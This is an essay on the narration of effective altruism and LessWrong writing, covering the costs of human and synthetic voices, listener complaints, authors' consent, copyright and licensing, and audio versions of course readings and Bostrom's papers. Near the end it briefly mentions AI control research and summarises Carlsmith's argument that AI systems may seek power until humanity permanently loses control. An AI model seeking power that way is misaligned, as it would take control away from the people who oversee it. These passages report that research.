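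TYPE III AUDIO's human narrations cost much more than $30. In August 2023 the company put the price at $500 per finished hour, or about $250 for a half-hour episode. Its review of late 2022 cites an industry standard of three to six hours of narration and editing for each finished hour. The company released 31.5 hours of human narration in the three months the review covers, which implies roughly 95 to 190 hours of work. Nonlinear's figure was a minimum for remote workers, whereas TYPE III AUDIO also had an audio engineer and people checking quality.

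The company originally planned to produce 500 hours of human narration in its first year. At $500 an hour, this would have cost $250,000, most of its $300,000 grant.

Text-to-speech providers charge by the character. In July 2023, peterhartree and colleagues put the price per million characters at $16 for Microsoft's Azure and $180 for ElevenLabs, whose voices some listeners found more natural. They counted a million characters as roughly 200,000 words and an hour of audio as roughly 9,000 words. An hour of audio therefore takes about 45,000 characters, which cost about $0.72 with Azure and $8.10 with ElevenLabs.

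They rounded these figures to $1 and $10 an hour. This is reasonable because English text averages closer to six characters a word than five, counting spaces, and at six the figures would be $0.86 and $9.72.

The difference is easier to see with a long text. In late 2025 LessWrong released a narration of Yudkowsky's "On Fleshling Safety", a fictional dialogue of about 23,000 words. It lasts 2 hours and 22 minutes. At the 2023 prices, the three options would have cost:

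| Narrator | One hour of audio | The 23,000-word dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Human, through TYPE III AUDIO | $500 | about $1,190 |
| ElevenLabs | $8.10 | $20.70 |
| Azure | $0.72 | $1.84 |

A person would also have needed 7 to 14 hours to record and edit it. These were the prices when the forums made their choice, and current rates may differ.

The table understates the cost of AI narration because it leaves out the people who build and maintain the system. At $1 an hour, the speech for the roughly 500 hours of AI narration in TYPE III AUDIO's first year would have cost $500, out of total spending of about $320,000. The saving comes once the system exists, because each additional post then costs almost nothing. An EA Forum staff member told users that AI could narrate every post on the site for the price of having professionals narrate a few posts a week.

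Human narration wasn't very expensive per listener, though. The EA Forum's feeds had several hundred subscribers in August 2023, and an hour-long reading heard by 500 people would have cost about a dollar per listener. But most posts would never have found 500 listeners, and someone had to pay for the narration before knowing which ones would.

### How soon the audio is ready

The same staff member also argued that most engagement with a post comes in its first few days, and definitely within the first week, so a human narration has to come out quickly to be of much use, which is tricky to arrange.

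David Reinstein, who had co-founded the volunteer EA Forum Podcast, disagreed. He replied that most posts aren't urgent, and that people get value from listening even if they don't comment. He also wanted the forum to encourage longer discussions that people return to, so that nobody feels they have to respond immediately.

LessWrong's main feed allows a rough check on how long human readings took, because it carried some posts twice, first in a synthetic voice and then read by Perrin Walker. The episode lists that LessWrong published for late 2023 and LessWrong for early 2024 include four such pairs:

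| Post | AI narration | Human reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 6D effect" | 9 November 2023, 5 min | 23 November 2023, 6 min | 14 days |
| "Social Dark Matter" | 17 November 2023, 53 min | 28 November 2023, 66 min | 11 days |
| "Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety" | 28 November 2023, 77 min | 4 December 2023, 63 min | 6 days |
| "Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk" | 5 December 2023, 30 min | 10 March 2024, 24 min | 96 days |

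Only one of the four human readings came out within a week of the AI version. Recording time may explain only part of the delay. Walker was reading curated posts, and moderators sometimes curate a post well after it has collected its votes. He also released readings in batches, including four on 5 April 2024, perhaps because he was one person fitting the work around other jobs.

The seven AI narrations in the early 2024 list came out between zero and seven days after the original post, with a median of one day. By June 2026 LessWrong was releasing episodes in its larger feed within about a day of the post.

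For news, a two-week delay is much worse than a one-day delay. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, LessWrong's feed had a one-minute episode about it on 18 November, a longer account on 20 November and a third episode on 22 November, by which time Altman was on his way back. A human reading of the 20 November account, released two weeks later, would have been mostly of historical interest.

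But those were three of the 30 episodes released in just under five weeks. Others covered gene editing, children's outdoor play and how to phone old friends, and most would have been just as useful two weeks later. So Reinstein was right about most posts, except for a few that many people wanted to hear immediately, where the staff member was right.

LessWrong gave listeners a quick synthetic narration of some posts as well as a human one. Subscribers therefore received those posts twice, and the site still depended on someone to record the human version, which was slower and more expensive to produce.

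### LessWrong's change of July 2023

Walker narrated the first episodes of the LessWrong Curated Podcast, and many early listeners already knew him from the Slate Star Codex podcast. One wrote that they finished a very long post on AI forecasting only because of that earlier podcast.

The same feed began carrying AI narrations in July 2023, so people who had subscribed to hear one person got many new episodes read by a synthetic voice.

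In the comments on the podcast's original announcement, one listener complained that the podcast's quality had dropped dramatically as of 28 July. They found the synthetic voice unlistenable and missed the care taken in describing images. They asked LessWrong to reverse the change or move the AI narrations to another podcast.

A member of the LessWrong team agreed that human and machine narrations should be in separate podcasts. The team member said the site had somewhat less money than before, and that paying for a human reading of every curated post had become less obviously worthwhile. Automated narration was cheaper and easier to provide for many posts.

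A second listener gave up partway through a post about processor clock speeds, saying they would rather read the article than listen to a machine. A third, whose only regular contact with LessWrong had been the podcast, skipped the synthetic episodes because the voice's unnatural emphasis made the essays confusing. After months of only synthetic episodes, they had lost touch with the site and activated their account just to ask what was going on. They acknowledged being picky, and thought a podcast with a robot narrator was better than none.

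These are three people's views, and listeners who were happy with the change had less reason to comment there. For other commenters that July, having any audio mattered more than the voice. One had poor and worsening eyesight and did much of their reading by ear. Another was pleased that a dyslexic friend might finally hear their writing. Human narration had never covered more than a small part of the site, so these listeners gained access to far more posts.

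That August, peterhartree and colleagues ended human narration on the EA Forum. They cited the $500 price and data suggesting that listeners finished AI and human narrations at similar rates, but didn't give the rates.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A completion rate covers only people who start an episode, so the LessWrong listener who skipped every synthetic one would not have lowered it. People also read the curated posts while software read everything else, so the posts differed as well as the voices, perhaps in length. A better test would have given the same post to two random groups of listeners, one with each voice, and counted how many people pressed play and how many finished.

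Listeners who praised the human readings were also praising the way readers adapted the text. A person reading aloud can describe a graph, skip a list of links or say that a quotation has ended. Walker's reading of "Social Dark Matter" is 13 minutes longer than the AI version, while his reading of "Shallow review", a post that is mostly an index of research projects, is 14 minutes shorter. He may well have condensed parts of the index. The forums lost this adaptation when they replaced human readers with software, and a more natural synthetic voice would not by itself restore it.

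### Whether the human readings survived

Walker continued to read curated posts for a while, with listeners' help. In the late 2023 list, 8 of the 30 episode titles begin with "[HUMAN VOICE]", and nearly all of these episodes ask listeners to support the readings on Patreon, a site for regular donations. LessWrong never put the two kinds of narration in separate podcasts, which the first complaint had requested, but the label at least let people choose. A listener on the EA Forum had asked for the same thing.

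Human readings briefly outnumbered synthetic ones. Of the 20 episodes LessWrong listed between 20 February and 12 April 2024, 13 are labelled as human readings. Walker read 12 of them, which total about 4 hours and 19 minutes. At the company's 2023 price, that much audio would have cost more than $2,100.

Human readings are no longer a regular part of LessWrong's main feed. None of the 20 episodes listed between 16 April and 24 May 2024 is labelled as a human reading, and all of them credit TYPE III AUDIO. The 23 episodes listed for October and November 2025 also lack the label, and all eleven from 16 to 22 November 2026 are AI narrations. Some human readings may have come out between May 2024 and the autumn of 2025, and it is unclear whether Walker still records LessWrong posts for supporters elsewhere.

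### The vote on a new voice

As synthetic voices replaced human readers, the narrators had to choose which voice to use. Listeners had mixed opinions of the first one. In 2023 a LessWrong user said their enjoyment of text-to-speech depended on how grating the voice became over long periods, and suggested ElevenLabs. Later, an EA Forum listener complained that the narrations had fallen behind the technology, having listened to an audiobook for about 15 minutes before a glitch revealed that its narrator was synthetic.

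TYPE III AUDIO replied that Azure was still the best option, considering cost, speed, reliability and how precisely it could control the speech. It was surprised that nothing much better had come out, and guessed that something would appear later in 2024.

In December 2024 the company asked listeners on both forums which voices they preferred. It had reviewed at least nine services, including ElevenLabs, OpenAI, Amazon and Speechify, and chosen three new voices based on performance, reliability, customisation and price. It considered the three similar in emphasis, error rate and ease of understanding. Listeners could play samples and vote for a voice they loved or against one they hated. Voting was open until 16 December and took one to ten minutes, depending on how much audio they played.

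The existing voice, Ryan, and a new one, Echo, tied for first, but their lead was small and not statistically significant. TYPE III AUDIO kept Ryan for two reasons unrelated to the vote. Devoted listeners were used to the voice, so changing it would have a downside for them. The company had also found some evidence that more expressive voices are harder to understand at high playback speeds, and Ryan was less expressive than the alternatives.

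The tie seems more likely to reflect strong preferences that cancel out than indifference, since the company reported that preferences varied widely. It said its human narrators had also received "love letters" and "hate mail" in similar proportions. Similarly, a LessWrong user had written that several of their friends couldn't get past the narration in the existing audiobook of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction. The user hoped someone would make an AI version.

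The poll doesn't show whether listeners preferred synthetic voices to human ones, because a human reader wasn't one of the options. It also mostly reached people who were still listening, since anyone who had unsubscribed in 2023 because of the voice was less likely to see it a year and a half later.

Because the whole feed uses a single voice, the second reason for keeping Ryan also favours one group of listeners over another. A less expressive voice may be ideal for someone who plays everything at double speed. But the listener who lost touch with LessWrong had complained about unnatural emphasis, which a flatter voice doesn't obviously fix.

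TYPE III AUDIO said it would hold another survey, or simply switch, when better models came out. The only sign of a change since then is the stray Ava label in episode descriptions from 2026, and Ava may be reading only the image descriptions while another voice reads the post. Ava is labelled as an American English voice. Some listeners may have wanted one for years, since the question *Would you prefer an US English narrator?* appeared on the EA Forum during the 2023 pilot.

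### Authors who read their own work

Reinstein argued that an author's own reading conveys the writer's tone and intentions, which neither Walker nor the software can do in the same way. He sometimes added comments when he narrated posts. He recognised that many authors lack the equipment and that their recordings may be less polished.

The narration team liked the idea of authors reading their own work aloud, provided the author has real talent and enthusiasm for it and nothing better to do with the time. The team member who set these conditions was slightly worried that authors who love the idea would overlook the condition about time, but added that this was probably overthinking it.

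TYPE III AUDIO lists Joe Carlsmith, who writes long philosophical essays about AI, among its first five clients. It made a human narration of his report on power-seeking AI that lasts more than three hours. Walker read Carlsmith's essay "Deep atheism and AI risk" for the LessWrong feed in March 2024. Three weeks later, the feed used Carlsmith's own recording of "On green", an essay in the same series, with his permission. That recording lasts an hour and a quarter. By the industry standard, audio of that length takes about four to seven and a half hours to record and edit, which is at least a large part of a researcher's working day.

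Carlsmith also publishes his readings in his own podcast, so the LessWrong feed could reuse them. Holden Karnofsky had recorded his "Most Important Century" series too, and an EA Forum user suggested adding both authors' readings to the forum's feed. Forum staff were willing to let an author's recording replace the AI narration of a post.

TYPE III AUDIO tried to reduce the work for authors. It published advice on recording and offered to edit recordings that authors made themselves. In late 2022 it edited about 15 episodes this way for its first two clients.

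Some authors would still rather have someone else narrate their work. One, who wrote a series called Seven Secular Sermons, asked Walker to consider narrating it. He said his own recordings suffered from poor equipment and a faint German accent, and he was sure Walker could far surpass them. Today an author in the same position could use a synthetic voice, but would lose the performance that made a human reading attractive.

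### Podcasts with more expensive voices

Independent producers can afford better voices than a forum-wide service because they narrate much less. When AI narration came to LessWrong, one commenter was already making a podcast of Yudkowsky's latest fiction with ElevenLabs voices and offered to produce one or two test episodes for the forum's feed. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog has an independent ElevenLabs podcast in addition to the TYPE III AUDIO feed of his LessWrong posts.

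A hobbyist could afford to voice one long post a week with ElevenLabs, even though it costs more than Azure. An 87-minute roundup by Mowshowitz would have cost about $14.50 with ElevenLabs at the rounded 2023 price, compared with $1.45 with Azure.

Costs add up faster for a forum. TYPE III AUDIO was narrating over 500 posts a month by the autumn of 2023. If the average post lasted 15 minutes, that would be 125 hours of audio, costing $125 a month with Azure and $1,250 with ElevenLabs, a difference of about $13,500 a year. A project spending $320,000 could have afforded that, but it is a lot to pay when listeners disagree about which voices they like.

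Lifelike voices also need checking. One commenter who had used ElevenLabs estimated that generating speech for *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, at about 4.4 million characters, would cost $800 to $1,000. They warned that the software could be unpredictable with specialist terms and a version with several voices would take significant human time. A producer who enjoys the book may be willing to spend an evening correcting a chapter, but a service that releases more than a dozen posts a day can't give each one that attention.

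### Walker's forecast about human narrators

Walker expected to lose most of this work. Posting as Solenoid in *Things Solenoid Narrates*, he predicted that human narration by non-celebrities would be essentially redundant within one to two years. He thought people would still pay a famous actor like Stephen Fry, or want to hear authors read their own work. He wrote this between January and May 2024, so the two years ended in the first half of 2026.

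By then he had narrated about half of Radio Bostrom (a series of papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom), many of 80,000 Hours' web pages, most of the core readings for two AI safety courses, and essays for the forecasting site Metaculus. He had also helped TYPE III AUDIO build the AI feeds. He said the EA Forum's podcast seemed to be doing well without him, and he thought the change was probably a good thing.

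The forecast was right for forum posts, and if anything too cautious. The EA Forum had already stopped paying for human narration in 2023, and Walker's readings seem to have left LessWrong's main feed within months of his post. He had said he would fall back on two jobs, that feed and the Astral Codex Ten podcast, for as long as Patreon income justified the time.

Paid narration has also moved toward synthetic voices, at least at TYPE III AUDIO. In August 2026 the company's pitch to writers did not mention human readers. Its website still quotes praise from 80,000 Hours and the EA Forum that dates from late 2022, when the company had released 52 human narrations and was still building its AI system. Those two testimonials are best read as praise for human narration, although a third, from the co-editor of an online introduction to utilitarianism, is explicitly about AI narration.

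TYPE III AUDIO released new narrations of two parts of the 80,000 Hours career guide in May 2026, but it is unclear whether a person read them. Radio Bostrom's human recordings are still available, and a good recording doesn't need to be replaced if the paper hasn't changed.

Calling human narration "redundant" is also a judgement about whether it is worth its price. The forums could make that judgement even if some listeners disagreed, and the listener who went back to reading essays because of the synthetic voice still wanted a human one.

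## Authors' consent and copyright

Nonlinear converted posts to audio automatically, without asking their authors. Authors who objected could fill out a form to remove one article or keep all their work out of its library.

Castify, a company that sold audio versions of Yudkowsky's posts with his agreement, had asked for permission in 2012 when it wanted to add other LessWrong authors. It proposed putting the whole site under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse a text, even for profit, if they credit the author. Some users agreed, but others wanted a version that would also have let listeners copy the recordings freely. Castify said it couldn't run a business on those terms. One author offered all their posts, then withdrew the offer after remembering that their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), owned some of them.

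### The dispute over opting out

When a reader asked whether Nonlinear was getting authors' consent, Kat Woods replied that a bot did the conversion and that nearly everyone would want more people to read their work. She estimated that more than 99.9% of authors would be thrilled and that fewer than 0.01% would not. She wrote that asking each author "just wouldn't feasibly happen".

The commenter Linch pointed out that Woods's two figures don't add up, since 99.9% leaves 0.1%, not 0.01%. Another critic had expressed misgivings before Woods gave her estimate. The EA Forum had fewer than 10,000 authors, so that critic alone was more than 0.01% of them.

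A user named Kirsten wrote, "That is not how copyright works Kat!" Copyright law generally requires permission before someone copies a work, so an author's silence doesn't count as permission. Another critic argued that removing a recording later doesn't undo its publication, and that a single lawsuit could do a lot of damage, especially after Nonlinear had publicly seemed not to care whether the project was legal. The user Jonas_ thought the point about removal was too strong, citing the old website of Leverage Research, which was by then basically unavailable apart from its front page.

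One author was open to having their work in a podcast but wanted to look at each service first and decide whether to be associated with it. This objection had little to do with lawsuits. Woods's estimate doesn't address it, because an author can want more readers but not want to reach them through a particular organisation.

A user called eca defended Woods, arguing that only the authors could sue, so there would be no legal problem if they were all happy. eca compared this to founders who break minimum wage law by working unpaid for their own company. Someone replied that effective altruism organisations had used the same reasoning to justify misusing their data. eca's argument also depends on authors owning their posts, and the LessWrong author who worked for MIRI didn't own theirs.

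eca's argument was reasonable as a prediction about lawsuits. In the United States, the owner of an American work has to register it before suing, and usually can't claim the fixed "statutory" damages for copying that began before registration. Hardly anyone registers a forum post. But an opt-out form is poor evidence that authors are happy, because those who have never heard of the library can't use it.

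Woods's claim about feasibility was weaker. Alex Lawsen argued that a team able to write software that collects posts, checks their karma and publishes the audio could also make it message each author and wait for a yes. Someone answered that they would unintentionally fail to reply at least 20% of the time. If that is typical, the library would have lost perhaps a fifth of its posts by asking. That is a real loss for a library meant to be complete, but it doesn't make asking impossible. Nonlinear could also have asked each author once and recorded the answer, since it already planned to keep a list of people who had said no.

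Other commenters wanted the forums to collect consent. Ryan Carey suggested a checkbox or an email, and thought this might also raise the average quality of the library. A user called Sophia proposed a notice saying that anyone who submits a post agrees to an audio version. eca warned that a checkbox too small to notice would be legal but still wrong. Teo Ajantaival asked whether authors could hear their post first, since it may be hard to predict whether a text will be misleading in audio. Woods suggested that authors tell Nonlinear beforehand if they expected a bad result, or ask for removal afterwards.

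### Whether an automated voice is only a reading tool

One commenter felt uneasy about Nonlinear turning their posts into a podcast, but was clearly in favour of a browser extension that would read any page aloud equally well. They thought Nonlinear's library could be seen as early access to that technology, which made them more comfortable with narration by software than by people. A human reading would seem more like a "derivative work", a new work based on an existing one. Stefan Schubert pointed out that such browser extensions already existed.

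A listener hears the same words in the same voice from an extension or from Nonlinear, but the important legal difference is what happens to the audio. An extension produces speech for one person who has already opened the page, and it needn't keep a recording. Nonlinear made a file, stored it and distributed copies to anyone who subscribed.

US copyright law gives authors control over copying, distribution and derivative works, and a recording of a text counts as a copy. Nonlinear would therefore have needed permission or an exception whether a person or software read the text, even if a synthetic reading adds nothing creative and isn't a derivative work.

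eca suggested a service closer to the extension, a website where listeners paste in links and receive the audio in a private podcast feed. eca thought this would avoid the copyright problem, given how many text-to-speech apps already existed. That is less clear-cut, because the website would still make and send recordings, though each would go only to the person who asked for it.

The 2009 dispute over Amazon's Kindle involved the same distinction. The second Kindle could read e-books aloud in a synthetic voice, and the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, objected that Amazon hadn't bought the audio rights. Amazon answered that the feature was legal because it made no copy, created no derivative work and gave no performance, but it let rights holders decide whether to allow the feature for each title. No court ruled on the dispute. Even if Amazon was right, a service that publishes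 audio files couldn't have argued that it made no copy.

### The four fair use factors

Charles He argued that the library might be legal as fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. US courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use qualifies. His argument relied on a forum post from 2005, and he later called it "honestly ridiculous" for him to be giving legal advice. Carey thought the library probably infringed copyright.

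Nonlinear charged nothing and wanted to educate people, which helps its case on the purpose and character of the use. Carey objected that Nonlinear reproduced the text in another medium without transforming it. The Supreme Court has since strengthened this objection in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), where it gave considerable weight to whether the new use has the same purpose as the original. Nonlinear wrote in its launch post that it wanted more people to read the research, which is presumably also why the authors published it.

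**The nature of the work.** Courts allow more copying of factual writing than of fiction. Most forum posts are arguments or reports, so this factor helps Nonlinear a little, except with the short stories on LessWrong. Copyright doesn't protect facts and ideas, but Carey noted that the library also used the authors' exact words.

A narration uses all or nearly all of a post. The amount used counts against Nonlinear, although courts sometimes accept complete copying when a new purpose requires it.

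Carey thought a free recording substantially affected the market for a post because it stops the author from selling one. The reply to him was that forum authors don't make money from their posts, and that a podcast might even add to their reputation. That was right about most posts, but the law also considers markets that an author could reasonably enter. Castify had sold audio of LessWrong posts nine years earlier, so a market had already existed for a few popular writers.

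Overall, Carey had the better argument, and a later case supports him. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), an American appeals court ruled that a nonprofit library's free lending of complete scanned books was not fair use, even though it considered the lending non-commercial. But the publishers in that case were selling e-books of the same titles, so the harm to their market was much easier to see than it would be for a forum post.

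The argument for fair use is stronger for listeners who can't read print. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the same appeals court held that giving such people access to complete scanned books was fair use. This argument would cover only some of the library's audience.

Carey was less reliable on earlier cases. He cited *Righthaven v. Hoehn* as establishing that someone may post a complete editorial to discuss it. A district court ruled this way in 2011, but an appeals court threw out that part of the decision in 2013 and left only the finding that Righthaven had no right to sue. Charles He was therefore correct that the case didn't settle much. Carey's account of Google Books was accurate. Google won partly because it showed readers only short extracts of the books it had scanned.

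In 2019 Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, announced Captions, a feature that would transcribe audiobooks and show the words on the screen. Seven publishers sued, arguing that a licence to sell the audio didn't include the text. Carey also wrote about this lawsuit, but mistakenly said it was over software reading the publishers' books aloud. Audible settled in early 2020 and agreed to get permission before using the feature on those publishers' books. The case shows that publishers treat text and audio as separate rights, but a settlement creates no precedent, and Audible at least had a licence for the audio.

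### The EA Forum's Creative Commons licence

The EA Forum eventually dealt with the problem by changing the terms for everyone who posts there. *Changing Licences on the EA Forum* proposed a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial reuse, meant to help projects such as podcasts, translations and course syllabuses.

Many commenters wanted to drop the non-commercial condition. An employee of Manifold, a prediction market company, said the condition might make them reluctant to try new things with forum posts, even when they weren't charging anyone. The condition could also have raised doubts about TYPE III AUDIO, which charges its clients.

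Other commenters worried about losing control of their work. An academic explained that some journals require authors to take down earlier drafts, and publishers often want exclusive commercial rights, which an author can't offer after giving everyone permission to use the work. Someone who posted the first chapter of a novel might lose the exclusive right to sell action figures of its characters. Several people insisted that the forum couldn't relicense old posts without asking, and one recalled that the question-and-answer company Stack Exchange got into trouble for trying.

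The EA Forum accepted both criticisms. On 1 December 2022 it adopted CC BY 4.0, which permits commercial use, and left older posts under their existing terms. The change also covers comments and short posts, as the title *From today, all new Forum content* makes clear. Anyone may now narrate a new post without asking, provided they credit the author, link to the licence, indicate any changes and don't imply that the author endorses the recording.

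The *Terms of Use* (2022) of Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity then operating the forum, make this permission irrevocable. They also give the forum and its service providers a separate licence to adapt posts, so the official narrations don't depend on the public licence. Authors waive their "moral rights", which in many countries let them insist on being named and object to distortions of their work. The forum promises only to try in good faith to credit them where practical.

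The forum added the checkbox that people had asked for in 2021, but not on every post. It showed the checkbox to first-time authors and later moved it to the sign-up process, so a longtime user may not see it again. On the day of the change, one user posted comments before learning of the licence, then said they no longer wanted to use the forum.

Authors who want different terms can publish elsewhere and post a link, because the licence doesn't cover the linked page. If narrators read the linked document aloud in place of a short forum post, as one listener requested, they therefore need permission from whoever owns it.

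When the official narrations expanded to the archive in 2023, Kirsten asked whether the project had copyright permission for posts from before the change. The project conceded that it did not and promised to email the authors concerned. Another author had already found a recording of one of their old posts, which nobody had asked them about, though they were happy to have it. It is unclear how many authors received an email.

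### LessWrong's terms

LessWrong never adopted a similar licence. Its staff have said they want users to keep their rights, because some people were reluctant to post if it might stop them from publishing elsewhere. The current site inherited MIRI's *Privacy Policy and Terms of Use* from the old one. Under these terms, users own what they post but give MIRI a permanent licence to use it for the website's "normal and intended purposes". Users waive their moral rights here too.

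The terms don't mention narration. An audio player on a new post is easy to defend as a normal purpose, since almost every new post has one. Sending the recording to Spotify is harder to defend, and so is narrating an essay from 2010, whose author had no reason at the time to expect an audio player or a Spotify release.

Nonlinear couldn't rely on these terms, because the licence is for MIRI and not the public. The terms also forbid using a "scraper, or other automated technology" to access the site, although LessWrong provides its own tools for automated access and presumably wouldn't enforce the ban against a podcast. The library therefore depended on LessWrong authors not objecting.

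### Opt-outs and deleted posts

The official services made it less obvious how to decline. In their announcements, TYPE III AUDIO (on the EA Forum) and peterhartree and colleagues (on LessWrong) asked for feedback and invited writers to get in touch if they wanted their work narrated, but didn't explain what to do if they didn't want this. The company may well remove a recording if someone writes to ask, but for new EA Forum posts it would do so as a courtesy.

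Deletion is more serious, because the author may have decided that the post is wrong or even dangerous. Woods added deleted posts to the to-do list and said the team might take down a very clear "info hazard", meaning information that could help someone cause harm. Otherwise the team planned to leave moderation to the forums' voters. The two official announcements don't mention deleted posts.

An anonymous contributor to the licence debate warned that under Creative Commons, someone could legally build a rival site containing everything that EA Forum authors had deleted. They argued that this mattered on a forum where people discuss threats to humanity's survival. They later added that their point was less important because trying to suppress a text can draw more attention to it. The same licence would let someone keep a narration of a deleted post online, but the author could ask for their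 name to be removed from it, and CC BY 4.0 requires the publisher to comply as far as reasonably practicable.

### Disclosing a synthetic voice

Podcast platforms now have their own rules about copyright and AI. Apple's *Content Requirements* limits podcasts to material their creators have the right to use. Creators who use synthetic voices must also disclose this prominently, both in the audio and in the written information for every episode and show. Apple can label or remove podcasts that don't comply.

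LessWrong's episode descriptions don't appear to meet the second requirement. The curated feed in April 2026 and the larger feed in June both used the credit "Narrated by TYPE III AUDIO", which a new subscriber could easily take to mean a studio with human readers. The feed was clearer when it labelled human recordings, because listeners could infer that the rest were synthetic.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that, since 2 August 2026, companies providing systems that generate synthetic audio have had to mark the output in a way that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. The rules also apply to providers outside the European Union if people use the output inside it. Listeners may not hear the mark.

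Systems that don't substantially alter their input are exempt from marking. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) count translations and transcriptions as minor changes, but require marking for realistic speech in a specific person's voice. A stock voice reading a post word for word falls between these examples.

The law imposes a separate duty to tell the audience about deepfakes, which it defines as content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. A narration in a clone of the author's voice could easily qualify. A stock voice that reads everyone's posts is much less likely to, so Apple's rule is currently the clearer obligation for the forum feeds.

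## Course readings, research papers and books in audio

Reader votes select most of the forum posts that become podcast episodes. Course readings, papers and books have no such vote, so someone has to choose the text and then either pay for a narration or record it in their own time.

### The AI Safety Fundamentals readings

BlueDot Impact runs courses for people who want to work on AI safety. In 2023 its AI Safety Fundamentals programme had two main courses, one on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and one on governance (laws and policies for advanced AI). Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, maintained the alignment curriculum. Anyone could read both curricula online without joining a course.

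On 9 June 2023 peterhartree and colleagues announced that people could listen to most of the core readings. Perrin Walker had made the narrations for BlueDot, along with some for an advanced course called Alignment 201. The creator of Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, offered to promote the courses because people could go through the readings on their own. Another commenter, kuira, said they could easily listen and follow for more than eight hours a day, but got distracted after less than an hour of reading.

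By July 2024, BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals* feed for the alignment course had 83 episodes. Some are research papers and some are blog posts, including a 71-minute essay by Scott Alexander about a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. For that essay, BlueDot reused the episode from the Astral Codex Ten podcast. A few readings aren't about AI but give advice on getting feedback, finishing things and writing clearly, for the four-week project at the end of the course. The shortest of these is a three-minute note on writing by the programmer and investor Paul Graham.

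BlueDot wrote the episode descriptions for students who also had the course page open. One lists six numbered sections of a paper for students in a hurry, but doesn't give their starting times in the recording, which lasts over an hour. Another includes a question about "the previous video", which isn't in the podcast. The episode on a paper about the limits of training AI with human feedback mistakenly has a different paper's description, and the source link for an article about watermarks wrongly leads to research on the inner workings of neural networks.

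### When the curriculum changes

BlueDot seems to keep its old recordings when it changes its courses. Podcast Details, a podcast directory, lists dozens of them in a combined AI Safety Fundamentals feed, all dated 4 January 2025, which is presumably when BlueDot merged its feeds. These dates don't show how old a reading is. "Four Background Claims", a 2015 essay from MIRI, has the 2025 date but was already in the alignment feed in May 2023.

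BlueDot added at least five readings in September 2025. One was a ten-minute introduction to AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. Another, lasting 2 hours and 19 minutes, was "The Intelligence Curse", in which Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that once machines do all the work, states and companies will have less reason to care about ordinary people.

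BlueDot then renamed the feed "BlueDot Narrated" and changed its subject to pandemics and biosecurity, which 22 of the newest 23 episodes are about. Only five of those 22 are also about AI. One episode is a narration of a table of accidents and attacks between 1975 and 2016 in which people caused exposure to dangerous pathogens. The feed had 207 episodes by December 2025 and now has 215. As of late August 2026, no new episode had come out since 16 January, and TYPE III AUDIO was listing the feed under its old name.

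BlueDot has probably removed or re-dated about five episodes since December. Thirteen episodes now come before the one that was first on the list then, but the total has risen by only eight.

The new episodes' descriptions don't credit a narrator, so it is unclear who or what reads them. The missing credit doesn't prove the voice is synthetic. In the old alignment feed, 24 of 41 descriptions credit Walker by name and 15 credit nobody, but several of those 15 date from May 2023, when Walker was making the narrations for BlueDot.

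Keeping everything is useful for people who want an archive, but the podcast is no longer enough for someone trying to take the course by ear. They also need the current reading list from BlueDot's website, and have to search more than 200 episodes for the titles on it.

### Radio Bostrom

Nick Bostrom is known for his work on existential risk and his book *Superintelligence*. In the summer of 2022, Peter Hartree led a small team that set out to record about twenty of Bostrom's most important papers. According to the launch post, *Radio Bostrom*, the team wanted to create a series of five to ten recordings that would become one of the best places to start with Bostrom's work, and to get the podcast onto the first page of Google's results for his name. It was also looking for a freelance marketer, who would have a budget of £1,000 to £10,000.

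Walker and Shaun Acker narrated *Radio Bostrom*. Bostrom gave permission for the recordings but had no formal connection to the project. The money came from a grant programme of the FTX Future Fund, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November.

Radio Bostrom was recorded quickly and had 27 episodes by 27 August 2022. Two days later, peterhartree (2022) announced the starter series in *An Audio Introduction to Nick Bostrom*. The episodes vary a lot in length. A primer on the "doomsday argument", which uses probability to conclude that human extinction is closer than people think, takes twelve and a half minutes, while a set of questions and answers about transhumanism takes more than two and a half hours.

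TYPE III AUDIO, which took over the project, counted about 13,000 downloads in the first four months, or roughly 480 per episode. A download doesn't show that anyone listened, and one person who downloaded the whole series would account for 27 of them. Still, the company called the launch modest, and the project had raised another $25,000 for a bigger marketing push in early 2023.

One commenter on *Radio Bostrom* asked why the team had picked Bostrom. They liked much of his work, but critics were using some of it, especially "Astronomical Waste", in hostile articles about effective altruism. In that paper, Bostrom argues that the future could contain so many people that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk matters enormously. The commenter worried that new listeners would hear something unpalatable and associate it with the whole movement. A forum feed with many authors carries less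 of this risk than a podcast about one philosopher.

The team hasn't added a full paper since August 2022, only two short clips in 2024. One is a 97-second announcement of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*. The other is an 81-second AI narration, apparently of the abstract of a new paper. The narration's description has "A-eye" where Bostrom wrote "AI", most likely because someone respelled the word for the synthetic voice and then pasted the script into the feed.

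The old recordings are still worth hearing, since the text of a philosophy paper from 2005 hasn't changed. But two of the 2022 texts were drafts, marked version 0.9 and version 1.10, and their recordings will be out of date if Bostrom revises them.

### Why Carlsmith's report works in audio

Joe Carlsmith's report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" lasts 3 hours and 21 minutes in BlueDot's feed, or about 30,000 words at TYPE III AUDIO's usual rate of 9,000 words an hour. Few papers are that long, but the report is probably easier to follow than many papers a tenth as long.

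Carlsmith starts with the general worry that people may create agents much more intelligent than themselves, which would have reasons to seek power. He then turns this into an argument with six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand the world strategically and outperform people at important tasks.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
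3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause a great deal of damage.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

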